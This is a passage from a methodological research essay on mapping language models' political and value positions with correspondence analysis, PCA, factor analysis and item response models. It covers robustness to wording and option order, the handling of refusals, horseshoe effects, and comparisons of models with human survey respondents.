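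The last test resamples the answers within each model. For each question, the analyst draws 30 answers with replacement from the model's original 30, keeping the same number from each option order, and recalculates the fractions. The analyst repeats this a few hundred times and aligns each resulting map with the original by Procrustes rotation, which gives every model a small cloud of positions. The size of that cloud is also the noise level for judging whether fine-tuning has moved a model.

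The baseline for all these results is again a set of tables with each question's answers shuffled among the models, keeping each model's fractions for a question together. Repeating the split-half test on several hundred shuffled tables shows how well two halves match by chance. The baseline has to use the same number of questions as the test, because chance eigenvalues are larger with fewer questions.

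Shuffling treats the 60 models as independent, so the test is too easy to pass when models in the same family give similar answers. A stricter version averages each family's coordinates, which leaves 12 points per map, and then shuffles the family labels on one of the two maps.

### Machine bias

There is evidence that models' real answers may partly resemble the shuffled table. Boelaert and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias*, tested whether language models can stand in for people in opinion polls. On each topic they found low variance and a strong bias, which "randomly varies from one topic to the next". According to the preprint's abstract, a model's answers to each question covered only a small region of social space, and the region differed between questions. Boelaert and colleagues call this pattern machine bias. It contradicts both the view that models can represent the public and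 the view that they consistently favour one social group.

A general axis requires answers on one topic, such as divorce, to help predict answers on another, such as taxes. If they don't, the only associations left come from near-duplicate questions, similarities within model families and chance. MCA would still return a first axis, and an analyst could probably name it. But its eigenvalue would be no larger than those from shuffled tables, and maps built from questions on different themes would not match.

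If a model gives nearly the same answer 30 times, resampling its answers barely changes its position, so the map looks very precise even though the answer may depend on how the question was phrased. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) gives the example of a request to choose a random number, where the usual answer changes from 42 to 3 when the request is reframed.

Boelaert and colleagues studied models that imitated people, so their finding doesn't settle the matter for a map of models. The effect on the map depends on whether different models' erratic leanings coincide. Leanings that all models share would be part of the average at the centre of the map and wouldn't separate the models. If each model had its own leanings, no axis would exceed the shuffled baseline, but if models in the same family shared them, the leading axes would separate families.

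Some evidence suggests that models differ consistently across topics. The dominant component that Plisiecki and colleagues found across 45 questionnaires could not have arisen if the models' answers were unrelated, although it seems partly to reflect answering habits. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks models by one measure of bias on three general surveys, and the rankings correlate at 0.54 to 0.63. For a reasonably large set of models, that is clearly better than chance, but it leaves more than half of the variation in ranks unshared.

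Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found less consistency. On 67 questions from Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, models agreed most with left-wing parties. When Barmettler gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums, most of the models agreed more with centrist parties. Among the eight models in both comparisons, a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which way it leaned on the referendums (rank correlation −0.25).

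Eight models are too few to rule out a real link, since a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant. The format also changed from four options to yes or no, and two models voted no on at least 83% of the referendums, regardless of the referendums' political direction. The two sets of questions clearly gave different results, but the difference may partly reflect how the models responded to the format.

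### Wording and option order

Early results on wording and order were discouraging. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, from 2024, tested 43 models on a US census survey and found that their answers depended mainly on the order and labels of the options. With the order randomized, the answers were close to random. That survey is a harsh test for a study of values, because it asks about matters such as household circumstances, and a model has none to report. Röttger and colleagues, also in 2024, found that models' answers to the Political Compass changed when they had to pick an option and when the questions were slightly reworded.

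*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of Röttger's instructions, such as "State your opinion on the following proposition", on four small open models. The choice of instruction significantly affected the economic score of all four models but the social score of only one, Gemma. When the analysis included versions of the models fine-tuned on eight datasets, the instruction affected both scores for all four. Temperature made no significant difference. A map changes only if models move relative to one another, which these tests don't measure.

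More recent work allows a better judgment. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, put 62 World Values Survey questions to nine models in twelve versions, 25 times each. The table gives the share of questions on which three of the models kept exactly the same distribution of answers:

| Model | Paraphrased | Options reversed | Both |
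|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53% | 69% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is a strict criterion, because one different answer in 25 counts as a failure. Still, all nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase was 27% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 118% for Llama 3.3 70B. These models date from 2024, and the larger ones were generally more consistent, so current models may do better.

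The order of the answer options can make a model appear to have a political position when it has none. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) calculated that a model which always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 4.36 towards the authoritarian end of the Political Compass. They averaged scores over four arrangements of the options and their labels, which returns such a model to the centre. They also tested eight models in 300 combinations of language, instruction, answer format and other settings. Changing the language alone often shifted scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

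*Measuring the Machine* (2026) used 6 to 20 paraphrases of each World Values Survey question and reports that answers sometimes changed with small details such as the capital letter in "God" or the spelling of "organisation". Averaging over the paraphrases gave more stable results.

### Are models consistent enough?

Differences between models are much larger than the effects of wording, which is the best reply to these worries. Barmettler cites a 2026 study by Sakhawat and colleagues in which model identity explained over 90% of the variance and phrasing less than 2%. Other recent results support this. In *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings, models' scores with normal and reversed options correlated at 0.93, or 0.73 when the models answered in their own words. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked 16 models for yes/no judgments about when to act, and the models ranked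 similarly in sensitivity across five rephrasings (0.87 to 0.94).

These are good reasons to think that wording will not ruin a map, especially one of large recent models. They are weaker evidence about individual answers, which MCA depends on, because the effects of wording can cancel out in a total score over many questions. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), nine models kept the same stance under four other ways of asking in 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue. Some of those methods included an argument for one side, which is a bigger change than a paraphrase.

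A high correlation between wordings can also hide shifts in the models' scores. Levy Yeyati and colleagues paraphrased the Political Compass by translating it into German and back. In English, the models' answers to the two versions correlated at 0.92 across all statements and models. But the economic scores of four of the five models moved to the right by 0.91 to 2.47 points. All five had originally been within 1.41 points of each other. The correlation is high partly because the models accept and reject many of the same statements. The models answered the two versions in separate sessions, so wording may not be the only cause of the shift.

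The useful figure for a map is the correlation, across models, between answers to two wordings of the same question, calculated separately for each question. It shows whether the models keep their positions relative to each other when the wording changes.

Rephrasing a question in the same direction is also an easier test than reversing it. When *Sensitivity or Criterion?* reversed the questions, seven of the 16 models kept the same tendency under all three reversed wordings, and four switched under all three. Those four seem to have preferred an answer word regardless of the question. A model can also be consistent under one kind of change but not another. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), one model's pattern of deference to the user had a reliability of 0.92 between two wordings of an opinion and −0.01 between two answer orders.

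The reply also doesn't address the choice of questions. Machine bias is compatible with perfect consistency across paraphrases, because a model could give one answer to every paraphrase of a question about divorce and one answer to every paraphrase of a question about taxes without the two answers being connected. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions Rozado's 2024 finding that models lean in the same political direction on different questionnaires. This finding, which is used in a similar argument, doesn't show that the differences between models are stable, because MCA removes a lean that all models share.

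Testing the wording need not take more requests. A study can ask each question in five wordings, three times in each of the two option orders, instead of asking one version 30 times. The total for 60 models remains 54,000 requests. Each wording then gives its own map from six answers per question, and the analyst can check whether these maps differ more than maps made from random sets of six answers. Base models may fail this test altogether. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a study in which their answers varied too much with the prompt to be surveyed.

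### A reporting standard

A published map should come with the table of answers, all the wordings, and the following results:

1. The eigenvalue of each interpreted axis, its range over samples of 20 questions, and the 95th percentile from shuffled tables with the same number of questions.
2. The median correlation between halves for each of these axes, once with the themes divided and once with whole themes kept together, along with the shuffled values.
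3. The theme and the family whose removal changes each axis most, and the correlation that remains with the original axis.
4. The Procrustes correlation and RV between wordings and between option orders, with the number of axes compared.
5. For every model discussed by name, the range of its positions over samples of questions and, separately, over resampled answers.

The analyst can give an axis a general name, such as "permissive against traditional", if its whole-theme correlation exceeds 95% of the shuffled values and its reliability after the Spearman–Brown formula is at least 0.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.33 between halves. Ranking individual models on the axis requires higher reliability, and 0.7 is a sensible minimum. Both reliability cut-offs are conventions, so their exact values matter less than setting them before seeing the map. An axis that fails only the whole-theme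 test can stay on the map, named after its theme.

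## Comparing correspondence analysis with factor analysis

Most researchers who look for dimensions in questionnaire answers use factor analysis or PCA, which can find different dimensions in the same table. If we score the answers in the ten-model example as 1 for agreeing, 0 for declining and −1 for disagreeing, the first principal component accounts for 95.3% of the variance and the second for the other 4.7%. The MCA axis that separated answering from declining, which accounted for 40% of the inertia, disappears.

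### What each method assumes

Exploratory factor analysis (EFA) begins with an assumption about how the answers came about. A respondent's score on question j is

x_j = a_j1 F_1 + … + a_jm F_m + e_j,

where the F's are the respondent's values on a few unobserved factors, the a's, called loadings, measure how strongly each factor affects the question, and e_j is error specific to that question. The errors are unrelated to one another, so the factors have to account for all the correlation between questions. In the example, questions 1 and 2 correlate at 1, and each correlates with question 3 at 0.894. A single factor with loadings of 1, 1 and 0.894 reproduces these figures exactly, and the remaining 20% of the variance in question 3 counts as error.

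PCA has no error term. A component is a weighted sum of the scores that retains as much variance as possible, whether several questions share that variance or it is specific to one. In the example, the second component mostly captures the variance in question 3 that EFA treats as error.

Exploratory factor analysis with two or more factors has no unique solution. Rotating the factors changes the loadings but reproduces the correlations equally well, so analysts usually choose a rotation in which each question depends mainly on one factor. Some rotations also let the factors correlate. Researchers in the French tradition of correspondence analysis usually leave their axes unrotated, because they regard rotation as a distortion of the cloud.

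MCA makes no assumption about causes or the order of the answers. Categorical principal component analysis (CatPCA) lies between MCA and PCA, because it can keep the answers in order but estimates the spacing between them from the data.

| Method | How it treats the answers | What an axis represents |
|---|---|---|
| EFA | As numbers with fixed spacing | An unobserved cause, separate from the error in each question |
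| PCA | As numbers with fixed spacing | A weighted sum of the scores |
| CatPCA | As ordered categories with estimated spacing | A weighted sum of the estimated scores |
| MCA | As unordered categories | A direction in which respondents differ |
| Item response model | As categories, usually ordered | An unobserved position that makes each answer more or less likely |

### Why numeric scores hide refusals

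*History of Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis* (De Leeuw, 2013) describes CatPCA and PCA as restricted versions of MCA. In MCA, an answer can take any position on each axis. In CatPCA, answer c to question j gets a single score z_jc, and its coordinate on axis k is z_jc × a_jk, where a_jk is the question's loading on that axis. A question's answers therefore lie on one straight line through the centre of the map, and the analyst can require them to follow their natural order along it. If the analyst also fixes the spacing between the answers, the result is ordinary PCA.

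On axis 1 of the MCA, the answers "agree", "decline" and "disagree" to question 1 have the coordinates +1.11, 0 and −1.11. These are in order and evenly spaced, so PCA, which codes the answers as 1, 0 and −1, can reproduce them. On axis 2 the coordinates are +0.50, −2.00 and +0.50, which are not a multiple of those codes. PCA therefore keeps MCA's axes 1 and 3, whose eigenvalues of 0.953 and 0.047 add up to 1, and drops axis 2, whose eigenvalue is 0.667.

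MCA gives the answers a separate set of scores on each axis, while PCA uses one set for every component. Suppose an analyst scored declining as 1 and any other answer as 0 on the first two questions. Those questions would still correlate perfectly with each other, but neither would correlate with question 3. The largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix for all three questions would then be 2, and dividing it by the number of questions gives 0.667, the eigenvalue of MCA's refusal axis.

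Numeric scoring also makes a refusal look like a moderate opinion. RRA declined two questions out of three, and it falls between the models that always agree and those that always disagree on the first component. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) avoids this by leaving refusals out of its main scores and analysing them separately, on the grounds that presenting two sides without judging between them is not the same as holding a moderate view.

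Averaging repeated answers creates a similar problem. A model that agrees 15 times and disagrees 15 times has an average score of 0, the same as a model that declines 30 times. In an MCA with fuzzy coding, the two would be far apart on the refusal axis. CatPCA does not solve this, because "declined" has no natural place on a scale from disagreeing to agreeing. The analyst has to treat refusals as missing or treat that question's answers as unordered.

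### Item response models

Item response models also assume an unobserved position, but they predict the probability of each answer instead of a numeric score. In the simplest useful version for yes/no questions, the probability that a respondent agrees is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β))),

where θ is the respondent's position, β is the position at which agreeing becomes as likely as not, and α measures how sharply the question separates respondents on either side of that point. Extensions handle several ordered answers and allow the steps between them to be unequal.

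Such a model can treat declining to answer as a separate decision. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) first modelled whether a language model would decline a political statement, then how far it agreed with the statements it answered. They used GPT-3.5, a small Llama model, and left- and right-leaning fine-tunes of each. The original GPT-3.5 declined 92.55% of the time, compared with 0.42% for its left-leaning version and 1.66% for its right-leaning one. A single agreement score would have hidden this difference, the largest between these models.

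The study's weakness is its sample. Wachter and colleagues followed a rule of thumb that requires at least five respondents per question. For their 105 statements, they collected 105 sets of answers from each of six models, for a total of 630. These show how the six models' answers vary, but they provide little evidence about how the statements would separate other models. The left–right dimension is also partly a product of the design, since four of the six models had been fine-tuned to differ on it.

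MCA is closely related to these models. In *Multiple Correspondence Analysis & the Multilogit Bilinear Model*, Fithian and Josse (2016) describe a model in which respondents and answers both have positions in an unobserved space, and respondents tend to choose answers near them. Fitting this model takes many steps, starting from the assumption that all respondents have the same answer probabilities. Fithian and Josse prove that MCA is equivalent to the first step. A related method in *Multinomial Multiple Correspondence Analysis* (2016) includes logistic item response models as special cases. An analyst can use MCA without assuming that unobserved positions exist, but the map approximates what a model with such positions would give.

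Fithian and Josse also simulated tables to see how much accuracy is lost by using the approximation. The simulated tables most like a study of language models had 50 respondents and 20 questions with three options each. When two underlying dimensions had weak effects, MCA estimated the answer probabilities slightly better than the full model did, with a typical error of 0.035 against 0.044. When the effects were strong, the full model was better, at 0.020 against 0.045. The full model tends to overfit small, noisy tables unless the analyst adds a penalty for extreme estimates. In one such table with six dimensions, the penalty reduced the full model's error from 0.115 to 0.028, compared with 0.071 for MCA.

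### When questions outnumber models

A correlation matrix computed from n models has at most n − 1 independent dimensions. If there are more questions than that, the matrix has no inverse, and maximum-likelihood EFA, a standard version of the method, cannot run. Other versions may still return loadings, but the data contain too little information to separate shared variance from error reliably. Plisiecki and colleagues therefore used EFA only for questionnaires where the models with complete answers outnumbered the questions, and PCA for the rest.

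PCA and MCA can analyse a table of any shape because every table has a singular value decomposition, but this doesn't show that the axes are stable. If 60 unrelated models gave random scores on 30 questions, the first principal component would still explain about 10% of the variance, and a dozen or so components would have eigenvalues above 1, a common criterion for keeping a component. The correlations are also imprecise, especially if models in the same family give similar answers.

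CatPCA is also prone to overfitting when there are few models, because it chooses the answers' scores to maximize the variance its axes explain. A question with five options has three spacings to estimate, so 30 such questions have 90, and some of the apparent fit will come from fitting these spacings to noise. Grouping the answers into three categories, as in the first study proposed above, leaves only one spacing per question, but it also leaves little difference between CatPCA and PCA.

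Having many questions is not harmful in itself. If the questions share a general dimension, adding more of them locates the existing models on it more accurately. But only adding more unrelated models can show whether the dimension would appear among other models.

### The Guttman effect

When all the questions have ordered answers, MCA often produces a map shaped like a horseshoe. A small table shows why. Suppose 64 models answer two questions, and their answers are related like this:

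| | Question 2: disagree | Question 2: neutral | Question 2: agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1: disagree | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Question 1: neutral | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| Question 1: agree | 1 | 6 | 9 |

Simple correspondence analysis gives two axes. The first has an inertia of 0.25 and orders the answers from disagree (−0.71) through neutral (0) to agree (+0.71). The second has an inertia of 0.0625 and puts disagree and agree together at +0.25 and neutral at −0.25, so the three answers form a U when plotted on both axes. If we instead score the answers as −1, 0 and 1, the scores correlate at 0.5. This correlation accounts for both axes, since their inertias are 0.5² and 0.5⁴. PCA of these scores has no component that sets neutral answers apart.

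The curve appears because distances in MCA stop growing once two models differ on every question. MCA does not use the order of the answers, so "strongly disagree" is as far from "disagree" as from "strongly agree" when the last two are equally common. Models at opposite ends of a scale may already differ on every question, so the distance between them is shorter than the steps along the scale would suggest, and the line of models has to bend to fit.

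The same thing can happen without MCA. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, mapped 401 members of the US House of Representatives by their votes on 669 motions in 2005. They calculated how often each pair of members voted differently and reduced the influence of large differences. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party, and PCA of the votes gave a similar picture. Their explanation assumes that members are ordered along a single scale and that each motion divides them at some point on it. If members and dividing points were spread evenly, the first principal component of the votes would account for about 61% of the variance and the second for 15%, even though there is only one scale.

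This limits what CatPCA can correct. It places the answers to each question on a straight line, so a five-point question can no longer form a U by itself. The two answers to a yes/no question already lie on a straight line, so with only yes/no questions, MCA, CatPCA and PCA of standardized scores give the same axes. If a questionnaire ranges from practices that nearly every model accepts to ones that hardly any do, the models may form a horseshoe whichever method the analyst uses.

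A Guttman effect and a habit of giving extreme answers can both produce an axis that separates extreme from middling answers, and the eigenvalues help to distinguish them. If all pairs of questions correlate at about r and the answers follow one scale, Benzécri's corrected eigenvalues are roughly r² for the first axis and r⁴ for the second, so the second is about the square of the first, as with 0.25 and 0.0625 in the table above. If the second is much larger than that, the separation probably also partly reflects a response style.

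Opinions differ on whether to interpret the second axis. According to De Leeuw, the psychologist Louis Guttman, who published the equations of MCA in 1941, wanted a single scale and warned against extracting further axes. Stopping at the first axis avoids the horseshoe, but it can also miss a real second dimension, as happened in a study of British politics.

### A reanalysis of British attitudes

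In 2020 Lindell and Ibrahim published an MCA of eight five-point questions that British respondents answered in the 2016 European Social Survey. The questions covered left–right self-placement, income redistribution, benefits for working parents, a basic income, adoption by gay couples, European unification, immigration and taxes on fossil fuels. The first axis ran from left-wing and liberal to right-wing and authoritarian, and the second separated strong opinions from mild ones. Lindell and Ibrahim concluded that no other division mattered much. They also found, to their surprise, that class had little influence on political attitudes, and that it made no difference whether people's capital was mainly economic or mainly cultural.

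Atkinson, whose model of French class positions resembled Bourdieu's, reanalysed the data in 2023. MCA again gave a horseshoe, and with Benzécri's correction the first three axes accounted for 68%, 23% and 4% of the inertia. Reducing each question to three categories raised the first axis's share to 84% but did not remove the horseshoe.

Atkinson then ran a CatPCA on the same answers, treating the answer options as ordered, and interpreted three axes. The first resembled the first MCA axis, although views on immigration, Europe, sexuality and fossil fuels counted for more than views on redistribution and welfare. The second axis separated people who were economically right-wing but socially liberal, especially on immigration, from people who were economically left-wing but opposed to immigration. Economic and cultural attitudes now formed two separate directions running diagonally across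 the map. A rotation could have lined them up with the axes, but Atkinson followed the French practice of not rotating.

Class was related to both axes. On the first, people whose mothers had degrees were 0.88 standard deviations from people whose mothers had no qualifications. On the second, business executives were 0.66 standard deviations from manual workers, and people in the top two income groups stood out as economically right-wing and liberal. Atkinson concluded that class substantially influences British political attitudes, and that both the amount and the type of capital matter. Lindell and Ibrahim had concluded the opposite from the same survey.

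CatPCA accounts for only part of the reversal. Lindell and Ibrahim had used the official British classification of occupations, and Atkinson replaced it with one designed to separate the amount of capital from its type. That change alone revealed a stronger link with class on the MCA map. The evidence that the type of capital matters is weaker. In the most relevant comparison, business executives and people in the occupations richest in cultural capital were only 0.28 apart on the second axis, which is below the usual threshold of 0.4 for a notable gap and barely significant (t = 1.97). The separation of economic from cultural attitudes is better supported and agrees with earlier studies.

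The MCA also showed that separation, on its third axis, which divided left-liberal respondents into pro-European liberals and economic egalitarians. This is close to CatPCA's second axis. Lindell and Ibrahim had set the third axis aside as a variant of the first, although in their own analysis it had about as much inertia as the second. In Atkinson's replication, its corrected share of inertia was only 4%, which would have been a better reason to ignore it. Fithian and Josse found the same pattern in one of their simulations, where they knew the true dimensions. MCA's second axis was a horseshoe, and its third matched the true second dimension.

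The horseshoe may have been more than a side effect of ordered answers. The second axis's corrected share is about 0.34 times the first's, and a single scale would produce that ratio only if the questions correlated at about 0.58. That correlation seems high for topics as different as a basic income and adoption by gay couples. Some respondents probably prefer strong answers whatever the topic, as in the survey on working women that Greenacre analysed.

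### The case for each method

The main argument for MCA is that it can reveal unexpected patterns, including refusals and neutral answers that form their own groups. This is especially useful for language models. If a developer trains a model to avoid taking sides, its "neither agree nor disagree" may have more in common with a refusal than with a mild opinion. MCA can place the neutral answer and the refusal together, whereas a method that assumes an ordered scale puts the neutral answer between agreeing and disagreeing from the start.

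CatPCA is better at finding a second dimension of opinion when the answers have a real order. It describes each question with one direction instead of a separate point for every answer, which makes the map easier to read. But the result depends on which questions the analyst treats as ordered, and an analyst who starts with CatPCA may never notice the horseshoe. Atkinson therefore recommends running MCA first.

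PCA is the simplest choice when the data are already numerical, such as average ratings over many repeated answers. It also makes the results easier to compare with existing maps of language models, since most of them use PCA. However, it assumes that every step on a scale is the same size.

EFA is the right method when the aim is to measure a trait and there is good reason to think the trait affects the answers. It also separates out error, which can matter a great deal if each question is a poor measure by itself. For language models, it is harder to defend the assumption that the answers have a trait as their common cause. Two models may give the same answers about divorce and taxes because one learned from the other's outputs, even if no general disposition connects the two topics. EFA would represent that inheritance as a factor. The other methods would also produce an axis from it,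 but using them doesn't require assuming that the axis is a cause.

### Models, personas and question texts

Researchers have applied all these methods to language models, but often to different kinds of variation. A statement such as "tradition and conformity go together in language models" could mean that models which favour one also favour the other, that a single model playing a traditional character also gives conformist answers, or that the two sets of questions use similar words.

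| What varies | Rows of the table | What a dimension describes |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One row per language model | How models differ from one another |
| Personas | One row per character played by the same model | How that model thinks characters differ |
| Question texts | One row per question, with numbers that represent its meaning | Which questions are about similar things |

Only the first kind of table can produce a map of models' values. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) clearly uses the second. Rozen and colleagues gave six models a 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which covers 19 values, and ran it 300 times per model with each of five kinds of instruction. In people, the correlations between these values form a circle, with compatible values such as self-direction and stimulation next to each other and conflicting ones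 on opposite sides. The study measured how far each model's map of the values departed from the human circle, with 0 meaning a perfect match.

With the plain questionnaire and the least random sampling, the figure was 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Gemini Pro. The answers either hardly varied from run to run or were inconsistent across questions about the same value. When the instructions told the model to answer as a person who stressed a particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws, the figures fell to 0.23 and 0.11. A model given one value also rated neighbouring values highly and opposite values low, which produced the circle. The experiment shows that these models have learned which values go together in people, but not that GPT-4 and Gemini differ from each other along the same dimensions. A map of 60 models could have quite different axes.

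Giving one model the same questionnaire many times, without assigning it characters, is not equivalent to surveying a population either. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, collected 401 sets of answers to two personality questionnaires from each of three GPT models, varying the randomness of the sampling. One model gave the same answer to some questions every time, which made factor analysis impossible for that model. For the other two, the answers to one questionnaire had too little shared structure to analyse. On the other questionnaire, a test for the structure found in people gave no usable result for either model. Peereboom and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether a language model resembles a population or an individual, and that nobody can validate a questionnaire on one individual.

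The number of dimensions also depends on which model generates the answers. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), separate factor analyses of survey answers about learning habits suggested four factors for Gemini, five for Claude and Mistral, six for GPT and seven for Llama. Pooling such answers into one table would mix differences between models with variation within each model. A table with 300 personas from each of 60 models would have 18,000 rows, and its leading axes could easily describe differences between personas rather than between models.

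Personas can have a strong structure. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and ran PCA on the models' internal activity. In all three, the first component ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to roles that resemble a helpful assistant, such as consultants and reviewers. The models' normal behaviour was close to the assistant end. A map of commercial chatbots answering as themselves would probably show little of this dimension, because they would all be near the assistant end.

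The wording of survey questions can partly predict how people's answers correlate. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) used the same 57 items as Rozen and colleagues but collected no answers. They converted each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted the average of all 57 to remove what the items had in common. They then compared the similarities between the 19 values with the correlations in human answers from 49 countries. Across the 171 pairs of values, the two correlated at 0.74, so the wording explained 55% of the variance in the human correlations.

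This could partly reflect memorization, because the questionnaire and the theory behind it are public. But we should expect some agreement anyway, since people who value one form of tolerance usually value another, and the questions about them use similar language. An analyst mapping models can calculate how similar each pair of questions is in wording and compare that with how closely models' answers to them are associated. If the two match closely, the map may mostly show that models answer similarly worded questions consistently. Associations between questions with little wording in common, such as those about divorce and taxes, are better evidence of a general dimension of values.

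### Choosing a method

For a table with one row per language model, the choice can follow these rules:

1. Run MCA first, with "declined" active and then passive. If refusals or answers without a natural order account for much of the map, keep MCA as the main method.
2. If every question is yes/no and refusals are rare or passive, MCA is enough. PCA and CatPCA would give almost the same axes.
3. If the second axis opposes extreme to middling answers on most questions, read the third axis before setting it aside. Then run CatPCA with refusals as missing, and report both maps.
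4. If the data are average ratings and refusals are rare, use PCA. Check any result about moderate models against an MCA of the most frequent answers, because a model can get a middling average by giving opposite answers.
5. Use EFA or an item response model only to measure a trait defined in advance, and with at least five unrelated models per question. If 12 families behave like 12 respondents, that rule allows just two questions.

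An analyst who uses both methods should correlate their matching axes, as in the stability tests. If the correlation is above about 0.9, the choice of method hardly matters for that axis, and one map is enough for the main text. If an axis appears with only one method, the report should include both maps and state which assumption causes the difference, such as an assumption about the order of the answers or the treatment of refusals. A conclusion about which developer's models are more permissive should not depend on that assumption unless the analyst can defend it.

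## Putting models and people on the same map

A lean that all models share doesn't appear on a map of models alone. To find out whether models as a group are more secular or more permissive than people, an analyst also needs people who answered the same questions. There are three ways to combine the two groups:

- A people map takes its axes from the human respondents and adds the models as supplementary points.
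- A model map takes its axes from the models and adds the people.
- A joint map uses both groups to compute the axes.

### What each design shows

On a map built from people's survey answers, a model appears where a person with the same answers would. The analyst can add new models without moving the existing points, so studies that use the same human survey are easy to compare.

The drawback is that the axes reflect only differences among people. Refusals are the clearest example. If 0.5% of people gave no answer to a question about abortion, that category's squared distance from the centre is 1/0.005 − 1 = 199, and any model that declined to answer would be placed far from it. Analysts usually make such a rare category passive, but the map then no longer shows which models decline, even though this may be one of the largest differences between them.

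A model map does show such differences, but it can leave out the questions that best separate models from people. If every model gives the same answer to a question, the map has only one category for that question and can't use it to place people who answered differently. When Lam and colleagues had GPT-5.4 imitate Singaporeans, every imitated person rated benefits fraud 1 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10, while the real Singaporeans averaged 2.5. If all the models in a study agreed in this way, the analyst would have to drop the question from the map and report the disagreement between models and people separately.

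Researchers have also used other methods to derive value dimensions from models. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models' values with five factors. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlate positively with one another and negatively with risk-taking. Within each model, results from two different sets of prompts had an average correlation of 0.87. This is good evidence that a model ranks the five values consistently, but the correlation would be just as high if all models had the same ranking. Mapping models also requires the differences between them to persist across prompts.

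A joint map depends heavily on how much weight each group has. Suppose people answer 30 yes/no questions, 15 about sexual morality and 15 about the economy. On each question, half of the people give the progressive answer, and their answers correlate at 0.2 within a theme and 0.1 between themes. Sixty models give the progressive answer to every question.

| Rows used to compute the axes | Eigenvalue of the first axis | Share of that axis's variance that lies between models and people |
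|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.177 | – |
| 60 models and 95,000 people | 0.177 | 0.4% |
| 60 models and 2,000 people | 0.200 | 14% |
| Both groups, with equal total weight | 0.451 | 74% |

With 95,000 people in the data, their answers almost entirely determine the joint map. Weighting the two groups equally stops the larger one from dominating, but the first axis then mostly separates models from people, a contrast the analyst could have found by comparing the group averages. Centring each group on its own average would remove that contrast, but also the information about how models differ from people. Computing separate maps for people and models and then comparing them is generally better.

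### Why consistent models look extreme

The same example shows why models often fall outside the range of countries. A model that gives all 30 progressive answers has a coordinate of 1 on the first axis of the people map. The standard deviation of people on that axis is √0.177, or 0.42, so the model lies 2.4 standard deviations from the centre.

Now suppose that 60% of people in the most progressive country give each progressive answer, compared with 40% in the least progressive one. The two countries' average positions are +0.2 and −0.2, so they are 0.4 apart. The model is 0.8 from the closest country, twice the largest distance between countries, even though all its answers match that country's majority.

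A model that agrees with the majority of a progressive country on everything is unusual, because very few people do. This doesn't mean the model holds an extreme opinion on any particular issue. A report should therefore plot individual people behind the models, as well as the country averages, and give the share of people who lie farther out than each model it discusses.

### The Economist's map

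In June 2026, *The Economist* published a map of this kind after asking 25 frontier models questions from the World Values Survey. It placed the models on two axes that researchers had already derived from human answers. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival", an emphasis on economic security and safety, to "self-expression", an emphasis on personal freedom.

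*More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes *The Economist*'s article at length. Most models were in the secular, self-expressive corner of the map, generally further out than the Western democracies there. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, scored high on self-expression but was more traditional than nearly all countries. *The Economist* also tested Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Its answers rated God as extremely important and included the phrase "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain", which suggests that training text can greatly affect a model's position.

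Researchers chose the questions behind the two axes because they separate people well, but these questions may not separate models as well. The standard version of the axes, by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, also uses questions about how happy respondents are and whether they have signed a petition. Those two questions don't apply to a model, so its self-expression score depends partly on how it handles them.

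### 106 models and 95,000 people

Zhang and colleagues made a larger comparison, using 242 questions from the World Values Survey. They marked each question as counting for or against one or more of Schwartz's ten values, which gave every person and every model ten scores. The models answered each question in 625 imagined situations, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy.

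To compare a model with a country, Zhang and colleagues treated both as distributions in the ten-dimensional space and calculated the Wasserstein distance between them. The square of this distance is the squared distance between the two averages plus a term for differences in how the scores spread and vary together. The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484. Most models were farther than that from even their closest country, and about 91.9% of the squared distance came from the difference between the averages.

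This is good evidence that models' average profiles differ from those of countries, but consistency explains at least part of the difference. The scores add up answers over many questions, so the arithmetic of the example above applies to them too. Models look less unusual when compared with individual people. Zhang and colleagues divided the human respondents into five types, and one of these, with 10.5% of respondents, has an average profile 0.691 from the global human average. Claude Opus 4.6 (0.608) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.643) are closer to the global average than this group is, while GPT-5 (0.974) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.505) are much farther away.

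The imagined situations may also have contributed to the gap, since the human respondents answered without them. These situations make it harder to compare spread, too. Eleven of 21 representative models had less spread than any country, but a model's spread comes from changes in the prompt and repeated sampling, while a country's comes from differences between people.

### Why the UMAP picture is not a map of this kind

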